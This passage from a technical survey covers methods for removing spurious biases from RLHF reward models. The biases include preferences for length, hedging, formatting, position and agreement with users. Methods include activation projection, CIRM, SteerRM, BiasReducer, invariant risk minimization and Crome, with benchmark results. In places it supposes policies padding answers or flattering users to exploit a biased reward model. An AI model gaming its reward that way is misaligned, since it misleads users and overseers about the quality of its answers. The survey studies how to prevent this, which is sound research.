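- **Topic.** The researchers filtered film, restaurant and shoe reviews so that every positive one mentioned a particular topic, then trained policies to classify reviews as positive or negative. In restaurant reviews, the conditional penalty cut the bias linked to mentions of price from 18.9 to 0.5 and raised accuracy from below 75% to above 95%. In film reviews it also reduced bias, but average accuracy fell from 74% to about 59%. The unconditional penalty raised accuracy there to 88% but left more than half of the bias.
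- **Discrimination.** The penalty used 60 demographic groups as bins. An overall discrimination score fell from 0.121 to 0.084 with the conditional version and to 0.058 with the unconditional one. The conditional version increased one component, implicit gender bias, from 0.181 to 0.264.

Neither version was always best, and the researchers leave the trade-off between them to future work. They present the method as a remedy for many kinds of spurious correlation. The same loss worked for four kinds, but in each test they had to label every response with the relevant feature before training.

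### Projecting a direction out of the activations

A trained reward model represents each response as a long list of numbers, called activations, which a final layer turns into a score. Fein and colleagues look for a direction in activation space that corresponds to a bias and remove that direction without retraining the model.

For length, they use the padded solutions to mathematics problems and the concise originals. They record the activation vector $\mathbf h$ just before the final layer and average it over the padded solutions ($\bar{\mathbf h}^+$) and the concise ones ($\bar{\mathbf h}^-$). The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, is the bias direction $\mathbf p$. When the reward model scores a new response, they subtract the component of its activations that lies along this direction:

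$$\mathbf p = \frac{\bar{\mathbf h}^+ - \bar{\mathbf h}^-}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf h}^+ - \bar{\mathbf h}^- \rVert}, \qquad \mathbf h_{\text{null}} = \mathbf h - \alpha\,(\mathbf p^\top \mathbf h)\,\mathbf p$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the entire component along $\mathbf p$. To remove several biases, the method makes their directions perpendicular to one another and subtracts the component along each.

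If the final layer is linear with weights $\mathbf w$, the projection lowers the score by $\alpha(\mathbf p^\top \mathbf h)(\mathbf w^\top \mathbf p)$. Suppose $\mathbf w^\top \mathbf p$ is 0.5, and the component along $\mathbf p$ is 3 for a padded response and 1 for a concise one. Padding then adds one point to the score. A full projection removes that point, along with any information about quality that lies in the same direction.

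Fein and colleagues tested an older reward model based on the language model DeBERTa and four recent ones, three from the Skywork series and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The table shows each model's accuracy at ranking a correct solution above a wrong one of ordinary length, and how many percentage points that accuracy fell when the correct solution began with a hedge.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, padded correct answer | Same, after projection | Points lost to hedging | Same, after projection |
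|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 27.1 | 0.8 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones when their lengths were similar. Its 84% accuracy on padded solutions came from its bias toward longer solutions and disappeared after the projection was applied. The four newer reward models, whose training data had been curated against verbosity, all did worse on padded solutions. The projection recovered most of this loss in three of them, but the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to be statistically significant.

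The newer reward models penalize length in some settings, but on RewardBench 2 their scores rise with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Some of this correlation may be legitimate. The projection slightly increased the correlations, so a direction learned from padded mathematics captures an aversion to padding, not a general preference about length. For a later test on open-ended prompts, Fein and colleagues computed new directions from the longest and shortest responses to such prompts.

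The projection nearly eliminated the 22.6-point average loss from hedging. The reward models also kept some ability to judge when a hedge was appropriate, which is better than complete indifference to hedging. Before the projection, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain version of the correct answer to the hedged one 98% of the time on questions it had ranked correctly without hedging, and 94% of the time on questions it had ranked incorrectly. After the projection, these figures were about 65% and 39%.

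Removing too much can destroy this information. In another test, Fein and colleagues added a stated confidence of low, medium or high to each correct answer and checked which level the reward model scored highest. They then measured how well that level correlated with whether the reward model could answer the question. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, a full projection raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but $\alpha = 1.5$ reduced it to 0.01. For Skywork-Llama-8B, a full projection reduced it from 0.35 to 0.13. A developer would have to tune the strength for each reward model, which requires questions with known answers.

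Position bias was harder to remove. When a prompt listed several possible answers in a sentence, DeBERTa favored the last one and the newer reward models favored the first. On mathematics questions, the projection reduced the accuracy gap between the two positions from 37 to 9 points for DeBERTa, but only from 24 to 19 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing length, position and hedging together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues regard any loss below five points as acceptable. That margin is generous, because the five best reward models on the leaderboard are only about five points apart.

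### Comparing responses to the same prompt

Calibration fits one curve to responses to many prompts, while best-of-N compares responses to a single prompt. This matters because a reward model may favor long answers to one prompt and short answers to another. Fein and colleagues compared calibration with projection using 64 candidate responses per prompt. On open-ended prompts, calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts. But within prompts, the average strength rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and the correlation changed from positive to negative for several reward models. Projection reduced the average strength within prompts to 0.04.

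The selected responses improved much less than these correlations suggest. On mathematics problems, average best-of-64 accuracy was 62.1% originally, 61.2% with calibration and 62.8% with projection. The whole gain from projection came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four reward models changed by at most 0.2 points. On open-ended prompts, projection improved the length-adjusted win rate for four reward models and clearly worsened it for the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, which won only 46% of comparisons with its unmodified version. Lamparth and colleagues later re-evaluated both corrections under optimization.

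### Why agreement with the user resists projection

Fein and colleagues also computed a direction for agreement by contrasting answers that accept a user's suggestion with answers that reject it. Removing this direction made the reward models less likely to follow wrong suggestions in many cases, but also less likely to follow right ones. On one set of questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B favored the user's wrong answer in 16% of the cases where it could otherwise pick the right one, down from 37%. But when it would otherwise have been wrong and the user was right, the share of cases in which the suggestion helped fell from 57% to 17%. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on mathematics questions, removing the direction raised the rate of following wrong suggestions from 76% to 89% and lowered the rate of following right ones from 96% to 28%.

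The likely reason is that the activations represent agreement in much the same way whether the user is right or wrong. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations to distinguish the two cases. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.77. Similar classifiers for padded and concise answers scored between 0.84 and 1.00, and removing a single direction lowered most of those scores to near 0.5. To penalize only unwarranted agreement, a reward model has to use both the agreement and its own estimate of whether the answer is right, and subtracting one direction cannot do that.

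Fein and colleagues expect the same difficulty with reward models' bias toward the writing styles of particular language models. They argue that a single direction cannot remove this bias because style is entangled with content. To measure the bias, they calculated how much more probable each of 4,800 responses was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude, but all five reward models favored text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Some of this correlation may reflect quality, if that model's typical responses are better.

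### Editing several features at once

Three methods from 2026 edit a reward model's internals to correct for formatting and other surface features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* introduces one of them, CIRM, which covers length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt. CIRM finds the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with each feature and fixes those activations at their median values, so that they no longer differ between responses. This affects fewer than 2% of neurons.

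CIRM changed accuracy only slightly. Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 86.7% to 86.8% for FsfairX and from 89.0% to 89.1% for a second reward model. Both gained less than 0.1 points on comparisons where the better response was shorter, and both lost accuracy where the better response had fewer paragraph breaks. CIRM avoided the large losses that calibration caused on Easy comparisons, but mainly because it changes so little. A language model trained on FsfairX's choices wrote responses averaging 2,368 characters without CIRM and 2,345 with it.

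*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect on Markdown formatting. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The method compares 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown and one without, and picks the ten features that respond most strongly and consistently to the formatting. It then sets these features to zero whenever the reward model scores a response. Across six reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons rose by 7.3 points on average, while accuracy on Easy comparisons fell by 5.1. Accuracy fell by about one point where both responses had the same formatting. In a separate test on politeness, adding polite phrases to the worse responses lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and the same method raised it to 66.0%.

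Sun and colleagues conclude that a sparse autoencoder is necessary, but their experiment shows only that one crude alternative fails. They subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain activations from every response, formatted or not, at several layers, which reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%. Projection removes only as much of a direction as each response contains, and it preserved most of the accuracy in Fein and colleagues' tests.

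*BiasReducer* chooses its corrections separately for each dataset. For each attribute on its list, such as length, confidence or emoji use, it estimates a direction $\mathbf C$ in the activations and changes the weights of the final layer:

$$\mathbf w' = \mathbf w - \lambda\,\frac{\mathbf w^\top \mathbf C}{\mathbf C^\top \mathbf C}\,\mathbf C$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this gives the same scores as projecting $\mathbf C$ out of the activations. The method chooses $\lambda$ for each attribute to change the scores as much as possible without reducing accuracy on ordinary preference data by more than a set amount. Given a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores depend on them and how much each edit would change the scores, then combines up to four edits. This needs no preference labels.

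Averaged over five reward models, accuracy rose by 8.3 points on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, by 18.0 on a set of human preferences that conflict with style, and by 6.9 on a third benchmark of biased judgments. All three focus on cases where bias misleads the reward model, so they would not reveal a loss like the one Sun and colleagues found on Easy comparisons. The policy results are more informative. When an edited reward model replaced the original, one policy's responses fell from 331 to 285 words, and their quality, as judged by another language model, rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10. A second policy's responses became shorter and less sycophantic, but their quality did not change.

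*BiasReducer* can choose only from seven attributes that its developers listed and learned to detect beforehand, although it describes its method as working without a bias specified in advance. The other corrections also need someone to supply the feature, as a character count, a set of bins or a collection of contrasting pairs. Shen and colleagues' bias-only expert is a partial exception because it learns whatever crude pattern it finds first, but this also means nobody can be sure what it removes.

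## Invariance across environments

A developer who cannot name a spurious feature may still detect it by comparing data from different sources. If correctness makes responses better, labelers should prefer correct answers by about the same margin regardless of who the labelers are or which model wrote the answers. The preference for a spurious feature is more likely to vary across sources. A training method that kept only the stable relationships could therefore discard a preference for length, or for the word "goblin", even if no one had identified it in advance.

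Each source is an environment, a subset of the data whose spurious correlations may differ from those in other subsets. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of cow photographs from two countries. In one country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in the other 90% do. Grass predicts cows well in both countries, but not equally well, whereas the cows themselves look the same in both. Shuffling the photographs together, as is common practice, destroys this evidence that grass is a spurious feature. Developers lose the same kind of evidence when they merge preference data without recording where each pair came from.

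### What could serve as an environment

A useful division of the data changes the influence of spurious features but not the influence of quality. Two random halves of a dataset are useless because they have the same correlations. Preference data can be divided in several better ways, each with its own risk.

| Division | What may vary usefully | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator pool | How much people like long or confident answers | Some pools may also notice more errors |
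| Model that wrote the responses | How often long answers are also correct | Related models may share the same habits |
| Topic | Which styles accompany good answers | What makes an answer good may change too |
| Collection round | Response styles, as new models replace old ones | Annotators' instructions may change too |

Lamparth and colleagues note that estimates of a reward model's reliance on a feature depend on who supplies the labels, so labels from people and from language-model judges could serve as two environments. Splitting the data by topic is riskier because it could rule out features that matter. For example, conciseness matters in both summaries and creative writing, the two tasks that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar contrast, but it would fail a test of invariance across them.

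### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features that a model can use in the same way in every environment. Let $\Phi$ be the part of the model that turns an input into features, $w$ the final layer that turns features into a prediction, and $R^e$ the average loss in environment $e$. IRM minimizes the total loss $\sum_e R^e(\Phi, w)$ under the constraint that no other final layer $v$ would do better on the same features in any environment:

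$$R^e(\Phi, w) \le R^e(\Phi, v) \quad \text{for every } v \text{ and every } e.$$

The constraint requires a single final layer to be the best possible one in each environment separately. Because this is hard to enforce, Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole model and $w$ is a single number that multiplies its output. The gradient is zero if scaling the output up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment.

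Suppose that two annotator pools compare a correct response with a wrong one. One of the two is long and the other short, and the correct response is the longer one in half the pairs. Let $x_c$ be 1 if the first response shown is correct and $-1$ if the second is, and let $x_l$ record in the same way which one is longer. To keep the arithmetic simple, let annotators rate how much better the first response is. Their average ratings are

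$$\text{Pool A: } 1.0\,x_c + 0.8\,x_l \qquad\qquad \text{Pool B: } 1.0\,x_c + 0.1\,x_l.$$

Ordinary least-squares training on equal amounts of data from both pools gives correctness a weight of 1.0 and length a weight of 0.45. For a score $a\,x_c + b\,x_l$, the gradient in a pool where length has weight $\beta$ is

$$-2\big[a(1-a) + b(\beta - b)\big].$$

It must be zero for both $\beta = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Subtracting the two equations gives $0.7b = 0$, so $b$, the weight on length, must be 0. The weight on correctness, $a$, is then either 0, which predicts nothing, or 1. IRM therefore keeps correctness at full weight and drops length, without anyone specifying which feature is spurious.

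This makes the predictions worse on the training data. Excluding random noise, the squared errors in the two pools total 0.245 for the ordinary score and 0.65 for the score without length. The ordinary score has a total penalty of 0.198, so $\lambda$ must exceed about 2 for the score without length to have the lower total loss. A finite $\lambda$ still leaves a little weight on length. With win-or-lose labels instead of ratings, the best weight for correctness alone would be 0.87 in Pool A and 1.00 in Pool B, so even correctness would be only approximately invariant.

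Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on images of handwritten digits that they had colored red or green. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Color matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test. IRM reached 70.8% on the training data and 66.9% on the test, close to the 73.0% test accuracy of a model given only grayscale images.

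Distributionally robust training also uses environments, but it minimizes the loss in the environment where the loss is highest. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies this idea to direct preference optimization with labelled groups of annotators. It can keep a large group's preferences from overriding a small group's. If 90% of the data in the example came from Pool A, ordinary training would give length a weight of 0.73. Worst-case training would lower the weight to 0.45 but would not remove length. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the worst-case solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' losses, and a model trained on such an average can still lower its loss by using any feature that helps in every pool.

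### Group invariance in alignment

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, applied invariance to the policy and left the reward model as it was. They had no group labels. During reinforcement learning, a classifier sorts responses into two groups so that the groups' average returns (total rewards) differ as much as possible. The policy then maximizes

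$$\mathbb{E}[\text{return}] - \beta_{\text{policy}}\,\mathrm{Var}(R_{g_1}, R_{g_2}),$$

where $R_{g_1}$ and $R_{g_2}$ are the groups' average returns. The classifier and the policy take turns updating. The method also applies a stronger KL penalty to responses that probably belong to the higher-scoring group, which leaves the policy freer to explore on harder prompts.

The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on dialogue and summarization and compared it with a policy trained by standard reinforcement learning with a fixed KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and the table shows the percentages that their policy won and lost. The rest were ties.

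| Version | Harmful prompts | Helpfulness prompts | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 40.4 won, 25.9 lost | 29.5 won, 6.7 lost | 34.1 won, 17.7 lost |
| Without group invariance | 31.1 won, 30.1 lost | 23.4 won, 19.5 lost | 29.3 won, 24.4 lost |
| Without the adaptive KL penalty | 35.2 won, 28.5 lost | 24.6 won, 9.2 lost | 31.3 won, 22.9 lost |

Human judges gave similar results for the full method, and most of the gain came from group invariance. But Zheng and colleagues equalize average reward between groups, which differs from IRM's condition. The groups they found were easy data, on which reward rose quickly, and hard data, on which it rose slowly. If the reward model overrates long answers, a policy can pad its answers in both groups and keep the averages equal. The win rates are good evidence that the method makes training more stable and even, but they don't show that it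 removes biases that weren't identified in advance.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trains the reward model itself to rely on features common to two domains. Its method, DIAL, uses labelled preferences from a source domain and unlabelled data from a target domain. In a synthetic test, the reward model had to pick the odd one out of five foods. In the fruit training set, for example, four items were fruits and one was not, so "not a fruit" predicted the answer perfectly. A reward model trained only on the source labels often did no better than chance (20%) on other categories, whereas DIAL learned the intended rule. DIAL needed examples from a domain where the shortcut failed, but nobody had to identify the shortcut beforehand.

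Forcing features to have the same distribution across domains can also remove useful information. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the distribution of a true cause may differ between environments. If one source model answers correctly 80% of the time and another 40%, a representation with the same distribution for both cannot fully capture which answers are correct.

Some methods described in terms of "invariance" do not compare environments. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) argue in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* that IRM and robust training need annotations of spurious attributes, which preference data rarely have. The "groups" in their own method are mathematical groups of transformations, such as lengthening a response, and someone must list the shortcuts beforehand. Yang and colleagues (2026) pursue "causal invariance" in *Factored Causal Representation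 Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* by dividing the reward model's internal representation, without using environments.

### Inferring environments from a model's mistakes

When nobody has recorded the sources, a biased model's mistakes can suggest how to divide the data. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proceed in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary reference model, which will often rely on a spurious feature.
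2. Keep this model fixed and assign each training example to one of two environments so as to make the IRM penalty as large as possible.
3. Train a new model from scratch, using IRM or worst-case training on those environments.

Suppose a reference reward model has learned only to prefer longer responses. The split that most exposes this rule puts pairs won by the longer response in one environment and pairs won by the shorter response in the other. The rule is then always right in the first environment and always wrong in the second, so training across both strongly discourages the new model from using length.

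On the colored digits, this method reached 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments. Creager and colleagues also tested it on detecting toxicity in about 269,000 online comments. Here the inferred environments were the comments that the reference model classified correctly and those it misclassified. Comments were grouped by the identities they mention, and accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%. Worst-case training with the true group labels reached 69.8%. The method did not use group labels in training, but Creager and colleagues used them to choose its settings.

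The method depends on the reference model having learned the spurious feature. When Creager and colleagues reduced the share of wrong digit labels below 10%, shape became more predictive than color, and the reference model learned shape. Shape's relationship to the label then varied across the inferred environments, so the final model discarded shape and failed. Similarly, if a reward model has learned mostly about correctness, the method could discard correctness.

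### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that no method can solve this problem from inputs and labels alone. Their counterexample translates easily into preference data. Suppose that in a merged dataset the correct response wins 75% of comparisons and the longer one wins 85%. The four possible outcomes have these frequencies:

| Winning response | Share of pairs |
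|---|---|
| Correct and longer | 63.75% |
| Correct and shorter | 11.25% |
| Wrong and longer | 21.25% |
| Wrong and shorter | 3.75% |

Two histories could have produced this table. In one, annotators in both pools choose the correct response 75% of the time, and the winner is longer in 80% of pairs in one pool and 90% in the other, so correctness is the stable feature. In the other, annotators in both pools choose the longer response 85% of the time, and the winner is correct in 80% of pairs in one pool and 70% in the other, so length is the stable feature. The merged data are identical, so any method that gets one history right will get the other wrong. A developer who had recorded which pool each pair came from could tell the histories apart.

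Lin and colleagues prove that such an alternative history exists for any merged dataset of this kind. They also built a version of the colored digits in which color was the stable feature. Environment inference scored 67.2% on the original version and 17.8% on the new one, while IRM with the true environments scored 66.4% and 84.7%. Environment inference therefore works only under an additional assumption, such as that the reference model has learned the spurious feature.

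Their remedy is to use extra information about each example, such as when or where it was collected, to learn how to divide the data into environments. In a test on photographs of faces, the task was to recognize smiles, and gender was the misleading feature. Ordinary training had a worst-case accuracy of 47.6%. The new method did no better with one extra annotation, such as whether the person looked young, but reached 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which had the gender labels, reached 75.0%. Preference datasets could provide similar information by recording the date, the annotator and the model that wrote each response.

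The extra information must meet two conditions. First, it must not help predict the label once the true causes are known. Second, for every spurious feature, there must be a way to use this information to divide the data into groups where the feature predicts the label differently well. Annotator identity can easily break the first condition, because annotators produce the labels.

This difficulty did not appear in the two-pool example because correctness and length were uncorrelated there. Suppose instead that the correct response is the longer one in 75% of pairs in both pools. A score fitted on correctness alone then gives it a weight of 1.4 in Pool A and 1.05 in Pool B, because the weight also reflects the effect of length. The only useful linear score that satisfies the IRM condition is $x_c - 0.5\,x_l$, so IRM would produce a reward model that subtracts half a point from the longer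 response even though the annotators like length.

### Objections to invariant risk minimization

Even with accurate environment labels, IRM can fail if there are too few environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes a simplified classification problem with unlimited data. In the linear case, IRM is guaranteed to find the right predictor only if there are more environments than spurious features. Otherwise, some predictor that uses spurious features passes IRM's invariance test and has a lower loss than the right one.

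Adding headings to the two-pool example shows why. Suppose headings are uncorrelated with length and correctness, and have a weight of 0.1 in Pool A and 0.8 in Pool B, the reverse of length. The weights of length and headings then add up to 0.9 in both pools, so a score that gives 0.45 to each has no IRM penalty. Ordinary training would produce exactly this score. A third pool with weights of 0.5 and 0.7 would rule it out, but language has many surface features, and developers rarely have more than a few annotator pools.

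In the non-linear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores spurious features on almost all the training data and uses them everywhere else. Its IRM penalty is tiny, but on data sufficiently unlike the training data it behaves like a model trained without IRM. This is a serious problem for reward models, because optimization pushes a policy toward responses that are rare in the reward model's training data.

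Defenders of IRM reply mainly with experiments. Arjovsky and colleagues had already conceded that their theorem requires many environments, but they found that two were often enough in practice. Creager and colleagues likewise cite successes on non-linear problems with only a few environments. They also show that, for two classes, the division of the data that maximizes a softened version of the IRM penalty also maximizes violations of invariance, which partly answers doubts about what the penalty measures. Lin and colleagues cite work that attributes IRM's weak results in large networks mostly to overfitting. Other researchers have tried to reduce this overfitting by making the networks sparser or reweighting the examples. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) proposes a causal method for cases that the original linear theorem does not cover.

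These replies show that IRM can work, but not that it usually does. Creager and colleagues themselves cite a careful comparison on image classification in which neither IRM nor related methods consistently beat ordinary training. Lin and colleagues describe a guarantee for general non-linear features as an open problem, even when the environments are known.

### Biases that every annotator shares

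Invariance methods cannot detect a bias that is equally strong in every environment. If length has a weight of 0.8 in both pools, the score $x_c + 0.8\,x_l$ has no penalty and the lowest possible loss, so IRM keeps the length term. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that if a spurious feature predicts the label equally well under every available division, the method's objective will favor a solution that includes it.

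Small differences between pools help little. With length weights of 0.8 and 0.7, $\lambda$ must exceed 100 before dropping length beats ordinary training, compared with about 2 in the original example. Random variation between pools could then easily outweigh the difference the penalty is supposed to detect.

Shared biases are likely because annotators read the same texts and have many of the same habits. "Invariant Risk Minimization" (Arjovsky et al.) closes with a dialogue in which a character observes that human labels are caused by the input. If annotators label in much the same way, the relationship between input and label will be stable, and ordinary training should already predict the labels well. For a reward model, this relationship includes any bonus that all annotators give to length, so a method that finds the causes of labels is right to keep that bonus.

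*Against All Likelihood* (2026) defends invariance as a sign of truth, since a true statement should hold up across different channels of information, but a misconception common to all the channels would hold up just as well. Experimenters can avoid this problem by creating variation themselves. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of IRM in text classification, varies the strength of spurious correlations from one training environment to another, but this required knowing which correlations were spurious.

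A developer could try to create variation without naming any feature, for instance by giving one pool of annotators more time and a reference solution. Those annotators would probably rely less on surface features of every kind, but they would also notice more errors, so the weight of correctness would change too. Suppose the weight of correctness rises from 1.0 to 1.5 while the weight of length falls from 0.8 to 0.1, with the two features again uncorrelated. The only useful linear score that passes the IRM test then has weights of 1.04 for correctness and 0.74 for length, whereas ordinary training on both pools would give length a weight of only 0.45.

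## Training on altered examples without naming the feature

Invariance methods cannot detect a bias that every data source shares. Another approach is for the developer to list the qualities that should make a response better, which is usually a short list, and train the reward model to ignore everything else without naming it. To do this, the developer adds altered examples to the preference data. When the alteration changes a quality that matters, the developer labels the response that is better on that quality as preferred. When the two responses differ only in ways that don't matter, the developer labels them a tie.

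### Borrowing responses from other prompts

The simplest version specifies only that a response should answer its prompt. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM* ("robust reward model"), divide the influences on a preference label into two variables. The contextual signal $S$ is how much better one response meets the prompt's needs than the other. The artifact $A$ covers whatever depends on the responses alone, such as their length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. In their causal diagram, the prompt and the responses determine $S$, the responses determine $A$, and $S$ affects the label. They aim to remove a possible arrow from $A$ to the label. If $S$ and $A$ are perfectly correlated, as in the earlier example where every correct answer was 100 words longer, ordinary preference data cannot show whether that arrow exists.

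Both responses in an ordinary pair address the prompt, so a reward model can often predict the label without using the prompt at all. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues take each prompt and borrow the chosen and rejected responses from two other prompts picked at random. The six responses form 15 pairs, including the original one. The other 14 get their labels by rule:

- In eight pairs, only one response was written for the prompt. It wins, even if annotators had rejected it in the original comparison.
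- In six pairs, both responses are borrowed. The label is a tie.

Suppose a stock phrase opens 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones. On the original pairs, a reward model whose only input is whether a response opens with this phrase minimizes its loss by giving the phrase a bonus of 2.77 points. Adding six ties for each original pair lowers the best bonus to 0.30. In the other eight added pairs, the phrase is equally common in chosen and rejected responses, so they do not push the bonus back up.

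Liu and colleagues state that training on the enlarged dataset leaves no arrow from the artifact to the label. Their argument assumes that the label depends only on $S$ and $A$, that $S$ captures everything about how well the responses serve the prompt, and that the data contain no exact cancellations. The argument also relies on independence relations that the added pairs satisfy by construction. But the original pairs remain in the training set, and in the example they keep the bonus above zero.

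The labelling rule also assumes that a rejected response still answers its own prompt better than a response borrowed from another prompt. This can fail when the borrowed response is a refusal. "I can't help with that" suits almost any harmful request, yet the rule ranks it below a response that complied with the request. The method also cannot remove a bias that depends on the prompt. Agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, for example, is a response to that particular prompt, so it counts as part of $S$.

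The researchers tested the method by training reward models from Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, on 700,000 preference pairs. They added only pairs on which an ordinary reward model's probability was off by at least 0.2, which brought the total to 2.4 million. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose most on Chat-Hard, the benchmark's difficult conversational comparisons, from 51.5% to 65.6%, and fell on reasoning from 94.6% to 90.6%. A policy trained with the new reward model wrote responses averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416, and its length-adjusted win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. The new reward model was also less biased toward a phrase they had planted in the training data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that adding borrowed responses is effective.

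### Rewriting answers one criterion at a time

Relevance is a crude standard, since most real comparisons are between two relevant answers. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, specify more of what matters. Their method, Crome, has a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) create the altered examples in three steps:

1. **List the criteria.** For each prompt, the model names five criteria for judging an answer. When a user asked for a table of two causes of global warming, it named accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.
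2. **Rewrite the answers.** The model improves the rejected answer on one criterion, or worsens the chosen answer on one criterion, and tries to leave the rest alone. An improved answer beats its original, and an original beats its worsened version. Five criteria and two answers give ten new pairs per prompt.
3. **Add ties.** The method attaches two answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. In one case, two answers about the themes of a seventeenth-century comedy were attached to a question about standards for serial cables.

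The ties are meant to correct for side effects of the rewriting. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, so the reward model could learn from the rewritten pair that longer answers are better. Both versions are equally useless as answers to the question about cables, so labeling them a tie discourages the model from rewarding the extra words.

Srivastava and colleagues assume that the true reward depends only on the prompt and the criteria, and that this relationship would stay the same with other annotators or writers. Like Liu and colleagues, they drop the added pairs that an ordinary reward model already handles well. The final dataset is about 3.5 times the size of the original 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback.

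The training loss adds a penalty for ties to the usual preference loss:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{ties}} \tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log \sigma(\Delta) - \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores, and the experiments use $\lambda = 1$. The published formula has an extra minus sign before the tie term, which would reward gaps if taken literally. A tie with a gap of 0 has a loss of 0.69, the lowest possible. With a gap of 2 in either direction, the loss is 1.13.

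The combination strongly favors a reward model that uses the question. Suppose the same two answers appear once with their own question, where one wins, and once with an irrelevant question, where they tie. A reward model that ignores the question must give the same reward gap between the answers both times, so its total loss is at least 1.12. A model that uses the question can give a large gap in the first case and none in the second, which brings the total close to 0.69.

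### Results on benchmarks

Srivastava and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model from Gemma-2-9B. A pairwise model takes both answers as input and predicts which is better, while a Bradley–Terry model scores each answer separately. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

| Reward model | Average | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, ordinary training | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
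| Pairwise, RRM | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Pairwise, Crome | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |
| Bradley–Terry, ordinary training | 79.1% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| Bradley–Terry, RRM | 83.5% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Bradley–Terry, Crome | 85.5% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Crome has the best average in both settings, and the averages barely changed over three training runs. Giving RRM 50% more data did not help it catch up. In the Bradley–Terry setting, however, Crome was 3.3 points worse than RRM on Chat-Hard. With another base model, Qwen2.5-7B, it was also a point worse on Chat-Hard, though it was better with the smaller Gemma-2-2B. These losses matter because standard reinforcement learning needs a separate score for each response, which Bradley–Terry models provide.

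The pairwise Crome model was right 83% of the time on comparisons where the correct answer was at least 20 tokens shorter than the wrong one (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with 69% for RRM and 65% for the ordinary model. Some of this gain may have little to do with length, because Crome also improved greatly on safety, where the correct answer to a harmful request is often a brief refusal.

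On the newer RewardBench 2, Crome's overall lead over RRM was smaller, at 63.6% to 62.0%. Crome was 9.5 points ahead on factual accuracy but 5.6 behind on following precise instructions and 4.4 behind on mathematics.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test that alters RewardBench examples in ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as by paraphrasing them, adding quotation marks or introducing typing errors. The best reward models on the original benchmark all proved brittle under these changes. Srivastava and colleagues reconstructed the test because its data had not been released. On their version, the pairwise Crome model averaged 73.1%, 9.1 points above RRM, and did better on 21 of 23 transformations.

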